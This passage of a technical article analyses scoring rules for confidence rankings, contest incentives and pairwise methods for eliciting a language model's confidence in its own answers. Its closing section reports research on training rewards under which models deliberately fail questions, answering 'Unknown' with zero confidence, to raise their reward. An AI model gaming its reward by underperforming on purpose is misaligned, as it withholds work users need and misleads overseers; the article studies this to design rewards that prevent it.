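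The honest order puts the 90 above the 10. On average, it ranks 90 more pairs correctly than the reverse order if A is true and 45 fewer if B is true, so its expected number of correct pairs is higher. But AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and each pair counts about three times as much under B because few outcomes are negative, which leaves fewer pairs. The honest order therefore has an expected AUROC of 0.496, slightly worse than chance, while the reverse order has 0.504.

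### Conditions that restore honesty

Byrne proves that AUROC rewards the honest order if the forecaster knows in advance how many outcomes will be positive, because the divisor is then a constant. One Kaggle contest met this condition by telling competitors that exactly half of its 8,960 outcomes were positive. An evaluator could do the same by giving a model 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones to rank and telling it the split. The model's best strategy would then be to rank the answers by their chance of being right given that split.

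The score also rewards honesty if the answers are independent. The order of two answers matters only when one is right and the other wrong, and the number of right answers is then one plus the number right among the rest. Under independence, that total doesn't depend on which of the two is right, so the divisor gives neither an advantage. In the regulation example it does give one an advantage, because the batch has one right answer when answer 3 is right and answer 1 is wrong, but two when answer 1 is right and answer 3 is wrong.

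AUROC also rewards honesty when the answers share a hidden cause, provided that they are independent once the cause is known and that the cause never changes which answers are more likely to be correct. For example, a model may not know how hard a batch is, but a harder batch lowers every answer's chances without changing their order. AUROC doesn't reward honesty in Byrne's example with 100 outcomes, because the two theories disagree about which group is more likely to be positive.

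A batch of unrelated questions should come close to meeting these conditions, but one shared misconception can violate them. Suppose a model answers ten questions about a company's accounts. It is certain of five answers. Four others depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions, so either all four are right, with probability 0.7, or all four are wrong. The tenth answer doesn't depend on the table and has a 0.8 probability of being right. An honest ranking puts it sixth, above the four that depend on the table.

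Moving the last answer to the bottom of the ranking raises the expected AUROC. With probability 0.14, the model has read the table correctly and the last answer is the only wrong one. There are then nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the move raises the number of correctly ordered pairs from five to nine. With probability 0.24, the model has misread the table and the last answer is right. There are then 24 pairs, and the move lowers the number of correctly ordered pairs from 24 to 20. In all other cases, the two rankings score the same. The expected gain is 0.14 × 4/9 ≈ 0.062, and the expected loss is 0.24 × 4/24 = 0.04.

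Byrne calls the dependence in both published examples extreme and conjectures that AUROC may be safe when dependence is weaker. That may be true of general-knowledge tests, but answers to several questions about one document can easily depend on a single reading of it.

### Scores without the fault

The simplest repair is to divide only by numbers that don't depend on the results. For a score between 0 and 1, a designer can divide the points earned in a confidence pool by the largest possible total, which is fixed in advance.

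AURC also involves division, but only by the number of answers kept at each cut-off. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that ordering answers by their probability of being right gives the best expected AURC. This is because an error adds more to AURC the higher it is ranked. With four answers, an error adds 25/48 in first place, 13/48 in second, 7/48 in third and 3/48 in last. AURC is therefore a confidence pool with unevenly spaced points. However, it ignores how much each error matters to the user, and *UtilityBench* shows that when some errors matter more than others, the order AURC rewards can be arbitrarily worse than the most useful one.

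The way a score treats ties can also discourage honesty. Prati and Johari consider a rule that gives all tied items the best place among them. If two items have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and first and second place have weights of 1 and 0.63, the honest order has an expected total of 0.889, while a tie has an expected total of 1. Under this rule, a system can expect a higher score if it reports no order at all. Sharing the points equally among tied items removes that incentive.

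### A prize for the highest score

Suppose a pool has two independent games, whose favourites win with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Each contestant puts 2 points on one prediction and 1 on the other, and those who tie for the highest score split the prize. One contestant faces N opponents who all predict the favourites and put 2 points on the 0.8 favourite.

If the contestant is honest too, everyone always ties, and the contestant's expected share of the prize is 1/(N + 1). If the contestant swaps the points, there are three cases:

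- With probability 0.12, only the 0.6 favourite wins, and the contestant beats everyone by 2 points to 1.
- With probability 0.32, only the 0.8 favourite wins, and the contestant loses by 1 point to 2.
- With probability 0.56, both favourites win or both lose, and everyone ties.

The expected share is then 0.12 + 0.56/(N + 1), which is larger than the honest share when N is 3 or more. The contestant can also keep 2 points on the stronger favourite and predict an upset in the other game, which wins the whole prize whenever the upset happens.

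| Opponents | Honest order | Swapped points | Predicting the upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.307 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.400 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.176 | 0.400 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.126 | 0.400 |

Both departures lower the expected score from 2.2 to 2.0, but they make the contestant different from the crowd. A prize can therefore distort both the answers and their order. In *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools*, Clair and Letscher model real football and basketball pools, where favourites attract a disproportionate share of entries. Their strategies often earn orders of magnitude more than strategies that maximise the score.

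Adding more rounds doesn't solve the problem. In a contest of 100 such rounds against identical opponents, the contestant can swap the points in one round and copy everyone in the other 99. The expected share of the prize is the same as before, though only 1% of the orders are dishonest. This result depends most on the opponents being identical, because a single swap rarely decides the contest if their orders vary.

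A contestant who is ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose they lead a single rival by one point before the last round, and the rival has wrongly put 2 points on the 0.6 favourite. If the leader ranks honestly, they win outright with probability 0.88 and tie with probability 0.12, but if they copy the rival's mistake, they are certain to win.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that such hedging can persist however many events there are. In their example, one forecaster knows the probabilities and everyone else says 0.5 for every event. If the true probabilities are all 0.9 or 0.1 and there are at least 32 events, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by saying 0.7 or 0.3 than by staying close to the truth. Under the Brier score, honest reports beat the crowd if more than 70% of the events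 turn out the more likely way, while hedged reports need only more than 60%. With 32 events, the honest forecaster would lose to the crowd less than once in a thousand contests, so the incentive to hedge is tiny, even though each hedged report is off by 0.2. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

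### Leaderboards and choosing the best model

Machine-learning contests also give prizes to the highest scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest. He modelled the rival submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

This can happen without anyone planning it. If a developer tests nine copies of a model that order their answers honestly and one that swaps them as above, then keeps the copy with the highest score after one round, that copy is the dishonest one 17.6% of the time. The dishonest copy's lower average score does show in a longer test if it makes the same mistake throughout.

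When a developer enters several copies, variety among them can raise the expected score of the best one. *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (Decary, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) looks for sets of entries to a basketball pool that maximise this expected best score. Its best set of 100 had a 2.2% chance of winning a $1 million prize. In the two-game pool, two honest entries are identical, so the better one has an expected score of 2.2. Replacing one with an entry that puts 2 points on the 0.6 game's underdog and 1 on the 0.8 favourite raises the expected best score to 2.68. Whichever entry the developer keeps, its expected score in the next round is at most 2.2, so the winning score overstates its quality.

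### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues restore honesty by making the prize a lottery. With n contestants whose scores lie between 0 and 1, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. Contestants can't change the others' average, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would also produce probabilities, but that sum depends on the results, so it would bring back the fault in AUROC.

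The method also works for confidence orders if the score is the pool points divided by the maximum possible. If all ten contestants in the two-game pool are honest, each has a 10% chance of winning. A contestant who swaps the points lowers their expected score by 0.2/3, so their chance of winning falls to about 9.3%.

The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins. With n contestants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this method guarantees honesty only if contestants believe that the outcome of one event gives no information about the others, a condition that a shared misconception violates.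 A pool would also need one lottery per round, because a ranking doesn't give each answer its own score.

Separate lotteries also require far more data. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that with n forecasters, the number of events must grow in proportion to n log n, compared with log n when everyone is honest and the highest score wins. Suppose the organisers want a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best among 100 forecasters. By the paper's formulas, about 1,500 events are enough in an honest contest, while the guarantee for the lotteries requires about 444,000.

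Frongillo and colleagues also propose picking the winner at random, with each contestant's chance of winning changing only gradually with the total scores. This needs about as few events as a contest in which everyone reports honestly, but contestants may still misreport their probabilities by up to some margin γ. Ranking answers by those reports can reverse two of them only if the contestant's actual probabilities for them are within 2γ of each other.

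Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with one winner cannot make reporting honest probabilities strictly best unless it chooses the winner partly at random. Their proof relies on the infinite number of possible probabilities, but a short argument gives the same result for rankings. Suppose contestants rank two answers, A and B. Honesty is always strictly best only if a contestant who ranks A first wins when only A is right and loses when only B is right, whatever the others report. If two contestants rank A first and only A is right, both must win, which is impossible with one prize.

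### Scoring against the best forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that organisers are reluctant to choose winners at random, and that no major contest seems to have used either kind of lottery. Their alternative has no random draw and reduces the luck in the results by scoring forecasters against an estimate of each event's probability instead of against what happened.

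To score a forecaster on one question, the method finds the other forecasters who did best on the remaining questions, averages their predictions for this one, and measures the squared distance between that average and the forecaster's own prediction. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecast of 0.06 does badly under the Brier score, but it does well under this method when the average is 0.04.

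Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on data from a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and from a US intelligence programme with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, the method's scores predicted forecasters' errors on new questions better than their past errors did. But past data can't show whether contestants would be honest under the new rules. The researchers prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each contestant does best by being honest if the others are, but only for an ideal contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities, and only under assumptions about how forecasters err. They have not proved this for the method itself.

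One could adapt the idea to confidence orders by multiplying each answer's points by its estimated probability. With correct estimates in the two-game pool, the honest order always scores 2.2 and the swapped order 2.0, so the swap can no longer win by luck. But unlike scoring against real outcomes, this method assumes that forecasters make independent mistakes. If the contestants are language models that share a misconception, the estimate will probably contain it too, and the method will penalise a model that avoids it.

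### Contestants who care about risk

A contestant may care about how much a score varies as well as its average, but that alone is no reason to rank dishonestly if the answers are independent. In the two-game pool, the honest order scores 2 with probability 0.32 and 1 with probability 0.12, while the swapped order reverses those probabilities. The chance of scoring 3 is the same under both orders, as is the chance of scoring 0. Anyone who prefers more points to fewer should therefore choose the honest order, however they feel about risk. The same holds for longer lists, because the points from the other answers don't depend on which of two neighbouring answers is right.

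That reasoning fails when answers depend on one another. Suppose answers A and C rest on the same fact, so they are either both right, with probability 0.6, or both wrong. Answer B is independent of them and is right with probability 0.55. First, second and third place in the ranking are worth 3, 2 and 1 points.

| Order | Expected score | Chance of at least 2 points | Expected square root of the score |
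|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (honest) | 3.55 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| A, B, C | 3.50 | 0.82 | 1.66 |

The square root represents a contestant who values each extra point less than the one before, the usual description of risk aversion. That contestant moves B up for the same reason an investor spreads money over unrelated shares. A contestant who likes risk may move B down. If B had a probability of 0.60 and A and C each had 0.55, the honest order would put B first, but a contestant who valued the square of the score would put it last.

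Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it gives a model no incentive to seek or avoid risk, but a pass mark does. If a developer releases only models that score at least 2 points, the dishonest order in the table passes 82% of the time, while the honest order passes 60% of the time.

The designer can avoid this by using the score to set the chance of winning a single fixed prize. If a score of 3.5 out of 6 gives a 3.5/6 chance of winning, the overall chance of winning depends only on the expected score, so anyone who wants the prize should rank honestly. The contest lotteries have the same advantage.

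## Getting an order out of a language model

The best-studied way to get a confidence order from a language model is to have it compare its answers two at a time and then combine its choices. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this method in February 2025. With one addition, showing every pair both ways round, it goes as follows:

1. Ask the model all the questions and keep its answers. They stay fixed from then on, so that every comparison concerns the same answers.
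2. Pair each question with several others at random.
3. Show the model two questions with its own answers, and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly.
4. Show the same pair again in the opposite order. If the model picks the same question both times, that question wins. Otherwise each gets half a win.
5. Turn the wins into a score for each question, and sort the answers by score.

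Psychologists use the same method with people. In a confidence forced-choice experiment, a person makes two judgements, such as which way each of two faint patterns tilts, and then picks the one they are more confident about. Some people give high ratings on any scale and others give low ones, but this habit can't affect a choice between two judgements. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) cites work by Pascal Mamassian and by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau as the human parallel to comparing a model's confidence in two questions.

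### How many comparisons it takes

Shrivastava and colleagues drew 15 others to compare with each question in a set of 250, for a total of 3,750 comparisons, about 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs. Each question is also drawn for comparison with others, so it appears in about 30 comparisons on average.

If the model's choices were perfectly consistent, merge sort, a standard sorting routine, could order 250 answers with at most 1,745 comparisons. But merge sort never rechecks a choice, so one bad choice can leave an answer far from its proper place. Ranking the answers from randomly chosen pairs takes more comparisons, but the other comparisons can offset a bad one.

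Showing every pair in both orders would double the number of calls to 7,500. Drawing only 1,875 pairs would keep it at 3,750, with each question in 15 pairs. Some evidence suggests that this is enough. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open models judge which of two medical exam questions human candidates would find harder. Every question was in at least 40 comparisons, each run in both orders. When the researchers recalculated the scores from random subsets, most models needed only 10 to 15 comparisons per question to reach about 95% of the correlation with real difficulty that they reached with all the comparisons.

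More comparisons didn't help a model that judged difficulty poorly. On one of the two exams, Gemma 3 27B's judgements had a correlation of about 0.06 with real difficulty, whether it made 5 or 40 comparisons per question. These judgements were about difficulty for human candidates, and a model's choices about its own answers may be more or less noisy.

### Turning choices into scores

The simplest score is the share of its comparisons that a question wins. This ignores how strong the opponents are, so a question compared mostly with weak ones scores too high. Three methods from competitive games correct for this by treating each question as a player.

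**Elo** ratings come from chess. Every question starts at the same rating, say 1000. Before each comparison, the ratings R predict the chance that question i beats question j:

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. After the comparison, the winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance) and the loser loses the same amount, so a surprising result moves the ratings more. (The formula in the main text of Shrivastava and colleagues has the two ratings the wrong way round, but their algorithm has them right.)

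Elo's weakness is that its ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose K is 400, the value in the 2025 experiment, and the model picks its Suez Canal answer over its Erie Canal answer. The ratings become 1200 and 800. The model then sees the same pair in reverse order and picks Erie. Erie had only a 1 in 11 chance of winning under those ratings, so it gains 364 points and leads by 1164 to 836, although each answer has won once. With K at 32, the lead would be only 3 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each Elo update as a noisy step towards the ratings that best explain the results, and prefers the Bradley-Terry model when all the results are available. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on scientific questions, uses Bradley-Terry for the same reason.

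**Bradley-Terry** gives each question a strength s, and the chance that i beats j is

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose the model picks Suez over Erie in three comparisons out of four, and Erie over Niger in three out of four. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit both results exactly. They also predict that the model would pick Suez over Niger nine times out of ten, although it has never compared the two. Predictions like this make it possible to order 250 questions with 3,750 comparisons, without comparing every pair.

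Now suppose the model does compare Suez with Niger, and picks Suez only three times out of four. No strengths fit all three results exactly. The strengths that make the results most probable are 4.54, 2.13 and 1, the values at which each question's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

| Comparison | Predicted chance | Expected wins in four | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez over Erie | 0.68 | 2.72 | 3 |
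| Erie over Niger | 0.68 | 2.72 | 3 |
| Suez over Niger | 0.82 | 3.28 | 3 |

Suez has 2.72 + 3.28 = 6 expected wins, which matches its six actual wins. Expected and actual wins also match for Erie, at four, and Niger, at two. If a question wins all its comparisons, raising its strength always improves the fit, so there is no best value. Researchers therefore add a small penalty for extreme scores.

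**TrueSkill**, which Microsoft developed for online games, gives each question a bell curve instead of a single number. The centre is the best estimate of the question's score, and the width shows how uncertain that estimate is. A win moves the winner's curve up and the loser's down, and the curves usually narrow as results come in. A question's curve moves further when it has had few comparisons.

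Shrivastava and colleagues recommend starting with TrueSkill, but the choice of method made little difference on average. For each of their five models, the average scores of the best and worst of the three methods were within one percentage point of each other. The gap was larger on some individual datasets, such as medical exam questions, where Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5% with Elo and 79.2% with Bradley-Terry.

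### Scores that only look like probabilities

Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the three-question example, the strengths become 1, 0.32 and 0. Many versions of Bradley-Terry report the logarithm of the strength instead, which rescales to 1, 0.50 and 0. The order is the same, but the rescaled scores aren't probabilities, because the probability that the Erie Canal date is right can't depend on which scale is used. The lowest answer also gets 0 even if the model is 90% sure of it.

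The probabilities in Bradley-Terry are the chances that the model will pick one question over another, not the chances that its answers are right. Two answers with 0.61 and 0.60 chances of being right get very different strengths if the model always picks the first, while answers at 0.9 and 0.6 can get similar strengths if its choices are erratic. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) adds that only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every Elo rating changes no prediction.

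*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) measures the overconfidence of six models on programming questions, partly by subtracting each model's accuracy from the average of its rescaled Elo ratings. In Elo, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays the same. If the ratings are spread evenly around that average, the rescaled average is about 0.5 for every model. A model that is right 30% of the time then looks overconfident by 20 points, and one that is right 80% of the time looks underconfident by 30, regardless of how confident they actually are.

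Based on these scores, the paper suggests that stronger models may be underconfident, which their stated confidence doesn't show, but this result may well be an artefact. The finding that weaker models are overconfident is better supported, because their stated confidence also shows it. Anyone who needs probabilities has to add reference lotteries or checked answers to the order.

### What the 2025 experiment found

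Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models released in 2023 and 2024 on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets, on subjects ranging from chemistry and law to common sense. They compared the pairwise method with two others. The first was to ask the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The second, self-consistency, was to ask 15 times with some randomness and combine the replies into one answer and one confidence, which takes about as many calls as the pairwise method.

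The table shows selective accuracy, which is 1 minus the AURC, so higher is better.

| Model | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% |

On average, pairwise choices beat stated confidence by 3.5 percentage points and self-consistency by 1.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, because self-consistency beat pairwise choices by 0.1 points. Pairwise choices also gained less over stated confidence with this model, which the researchers attributed to its stated confidence already being good.

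The average makes the advantage over self-consistency look more solid than it is. More than half of the advantage comes from Llama, and without Llama it shrinks to 0.9 points. The last column also uses whichever of Elo, TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry did best for each model. With Elo, Gemini would have scored 80.9%, slightly below self-consistency.

Self-consistency had a higher AUROC than the pairwise method for three of the five models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, it scored 0.774, compared with 0.763 for the best pairwise result. For Llama, the pairwise method was again well ahead, at 0.856 compared with 0.774 for self-consistency. AUROC and selective accuracy can disagree because selective accuracy gives more weight to errors near the top of the order. Selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are right, and self-consistency can change the answers. The pairwise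 method did better than a single stated number for every model on both measures.

The results also varied by subject. Three of the datasets tested common sense and common misconceptions, and self-consistency did best in 12 of the 15 combinations of those datasets with the five models, including all five on CommonsenseQA. The pairwise method did best on science. With Llama on college chemistry, it reached 75.1%, compared with 58.5% for stated confidence and 48.6% for self-consistency. It isn't clear why the results differ by subject.

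Extra comparisons helped Llama more than GPT-4o. With 5, 10 and 15 calls per question, Llama beat self-consistency with the same number of calls by 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 points, while GPT-4o beat it by 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8.

The researchers also tried leaving out GPT-4o's answers and asking only which question was more difficult, which lowered selective accuracy from 87.2% to 81.9%. The new wording may explain part of the drop, but without its answers GPT-4o also couldn't check them for errors. The resulting order was still only 2.1 points worse than the one from stated confidence, where GPT-4o did give its answers.

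Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice in writing lowered the result slightly, to 86.8%, and made the replies longer and so more expensive. It sometimes invented evidence and ended up confident in both answers.

Hiding a model's answers from it may still help someone who wants numbers. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models for their confidence on each question first and for the answers separately, which significantly reduced overconfidence. This improves calibration, but an order has no calibration to improve, so someone who wants an order should show the model its answers.

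### Newer models and cheaper methods

No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison on 2026 models. In the closest follow-up, Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B choose between two questions before answering either. They found that training a model on one task, either choosing between questions or stating its confidence in numbers, did not reliably improve it at the other. A model that is good at one task may therefore be poor at the other, so a developer has to test both.

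Stated confidence has improved. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering are better calibrated than ordinary ones, and attributes this to the reasoning itself. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), such models had an AUROC of about 0.73 in mathematics and 0.77 in science and engineering when simply asked for a confidence from 1 to 100. The five older models in the 2025 experiment averaged 0.65 with stated confidence and 0.75 with pairwise choices. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but one stated confidence from a reasoning model now seems to rank answers about as well as 15 comparisons per question did for the older models. GPT-5.2's 0.88, on easier questions, is consistent with this.

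Research on other kinds of judgement suggests that comparisons help weaker models most. Xiong and colleagues also had their six open models rate the difficulty of each exam question from 0 to 100. Comparisons predicted real difficulty better than ratings in 11 of 12 tests. For the best of the six, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation was 0.42 with comparisons and 0.35 with ratings on one exam, and 0.44 and 0.41 on the other. But Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 and 0.49 with a single rating per question, about as good as the best combination of comparisons and other signals from the open models. The researchers asked Opus 5 only for ratings, so it is unknown whether comparisons would have improved its results.

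Users who can see the probability a model gives each digit can also average the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities. This takes one call per text, fewer than comparing texts in pairs. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models score texts for qualities such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. Pairwise comparison worked better than using the model's own scores from 1 to 9, which clustered around a few values, but the weighted average generally worked better than either. Merdjanovska and colleagues got a similar benefit from using this method for confidence. However, larger models often put nearly all the probability on one digit, which leaves little to average.

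Before paying for thousands of comparisons, a developer should check how well a model's stated numbers already order its answers.

### Asking for the whole list

Asking for a single ranked list seems to take far less computation than thousands of comparisons, but long rankings are unstable. In *Beyond Sampling*, Do, Han and colleagues report that models still give inconsistent orders when they rank a full list of candidates at once. They address this by generating several candidate lists, having the model rank them again, and merging the results. They studied ranking in general, and nobody seems to have compared whole-list and pairwise ranking of a model's confidence in its own answers.

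Short lists may be a reasonable compromise. A ranked list of ten answers contains 45 comparisons. If a designer shuffles 250 questions into 25 lists of ten, and does this four times, each question gets 36 comparisons in only 100 calls, and Bradley-Terry can combine them as before. But these comparisons carry less information than 36 separate ones, because a single mistake can rank an answer wrongly against several others. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that future work could compare more than two questions at a time and let the model report ties.

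### When the choices contradict one another

Models often favour the option listed first or the one listed last. Suppose a model picks Suez over Erie 80% of the time when Suez is listed first, but only 40% of the time when Erie is. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this kind of inconsistency and warns against fitting Bradley-Terry to such figures directly. Averaging the two orders gives 60% for Suez.

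In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the six models made the same choice in both orders for 69 to 86% of pairs. They did not become clearly more consistent as the real difference in difficulty between the items grew, so a reversed choice is poor evidence that two items are nearly equal in difficulty.

Shrivastava and colleagues do not report showing each pair in both orders. They pair each question with 15 others, and it is drawn as a partner about 15 more times. If the prompts put each question before its partner, a preference for one position would partly cancel out but still add noise.

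A model's choices can also be circular, as when it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three choices among three answers can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a model that picked at random would produce circles in 25% of complete triples. With 3,750 random comparisons among 250 questions, roughly 4,000 triples have all three pairs, enough to measure the rate. A rate near 25% means the choices contain little order. A low rate shows only that the model is consistent, and its choices may still be inaccurate. Gemma 3 27B made the same choice in both orders for more than 80% of the exam pairs, but even on those it picked the harder question only 54 to 57% of the time.

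Elo, TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry treat circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as noise around one underlying order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every possible pair of 50 items many times. Two tasks were factual, comparing the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The other two concerned jokes and moral dilemmas.

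If a model has one underlying order and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The models broke this rule more often than random noise could explain. They did so even among comparisons with the same prompt and order of presentation, so position bias isn't the cause.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model with up to five orders, in which each choice follows one of them at random. In most cases it predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry, with the largest improvement on half-lives and moral dilemmas. On city populations, one order was practically enough for three of the seven language models, and the other four needed the equivalent of two to five.

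The choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, reflected several orders, and Denver's place differed widely between them. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came 41st out of 50 in the model's main order. In the orders behind about 41% of its choices, Denver came third, nearly level with New York.

Nobody has yet run this test on comparisons of confidence. If the same thing happens there, an answer in the middle of a confidence order might be one the model is moderately sure of every time, or one it ranks near the top in some replies and near the bottom in others. More comparisons would make the answer's average position more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases. A developer can look for the second kind by comparing each answer's wins and losses with those its score predicts. An answer that often wins against high-ranked answers and often loses to low-ranked ones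 has no stable position in the order, and a reviewer may want to check it whatever its rank.

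## Training a model to order its own answers

During training, a model can change its answers as well as the confidence it states. If its reward depends only on how well it ranks its answers, it may get a higher reward by getting some of them wrong on purpose, because an answer that is certain to be wrong is easy to rank. The Brier score has the same problem when it is the only reward.

Suppose a model answers two unrelated questions, with a 0.9 probability of being right on the first and 0.6 on the second, and ranks the first answer higher. The designer uses the AUROC as the reward, or 0.5 if both answers are right or both are wrong, since there is then no right answer to compare with a wrong one.

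| | Only the first answer is right | Only the second is right | Both or neither | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC in each case | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Probability if the model does its best | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Probability if it fails the second question on purpose | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

In a confidence pool with 2 points and 1 point, failing the second question lowers the expected score from 2.4 to 1.8.

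During training, a model may happen to give up on a hard question and state low confidence in a few of its replies. If those replies receive higher rewards than the rest, the model will give up more often, without having to plan it.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

A designer who wants probabilities can prevent deliberate failure by paying for right answers too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty. If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

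p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the model reports q = p, and the first term increases with p. The model therefore does best when it gives its most likely answer and states its honest confidence.

This depends on the size of the penalty. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model gets more reward by deliberately failing every question on which its best answer is more likely wrong than right. With one point for a right answer and a logarithmic penalty, the same happens when p is below about 0.648. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus fully repairs the logarithmic penalty, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 0.

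In July 2026, Tan and colleagues described all the rewards that resist deliberate failure. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honesty and best effort together are never worse than any other strategy if and only if three conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) equals g′(c)/c at every confidence c.
- Their common value is never positive.
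- As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The equation comes from requiring the slope of the expected reward to be zero when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p. That slope is pf′(c) + (1 − p)g′(c). The sign condition makes c = p a maximum. It also means a higher stated confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.

The condition at zero confidence rules out deliberate failure. An honest model's expected reward is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), and given the equation, its slope is f(p) − g(p). Improving an answer therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, the gap between them is smallest at zero, so a designer needs to check it only there. With a single Brier penalty, f and g are both 0 at zero confidence,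 which just meets the condition. With a double penalty, f is −1 and g is 0, so the condition fails.

If the honest reward falls anywhere as p rises, a model can earn more by deliberately failing in only some cases. For example, a model that could be right 40% of the time can lower its accuracy to 10% by giving absurd answers in three cases out of four.

### How often models fail on purpose

Tan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. One of their datasets was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. The researchers removed two texts at random from each question, so some questions lost text that the model needed.

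| Reward | When deliberate failure pays | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, double Brier penalty | Below 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers, logarithmic penalty | Below 0.648 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | Always | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
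| Logarithmic penalty alone | Always | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results closely match the theory. The double Brier penalty cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, where more answers fall below the threshold. By the end of training, some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed if accuracy on other questions rises. A developer should therefore compare accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a copy trained only to answer correctly.

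The theorem shows when a model can get more reward by answering wrongly, but not whether it will learn to do so in training. With the double penalty, accuracy on hard questions barely changed on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath (31.9% compared with 32.3%), but on another, DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell below 0.1% at every level of difficulty. Accuracy can also fall under a reward that meets all three conditions. One such reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The copy of the model trained on it got only 33% of the easy DeepMath questions right, compared with 53% for the copy trained only to give right answers. The incentives can't explain that drop, so the cause is more likely some difficulty in the training itself.

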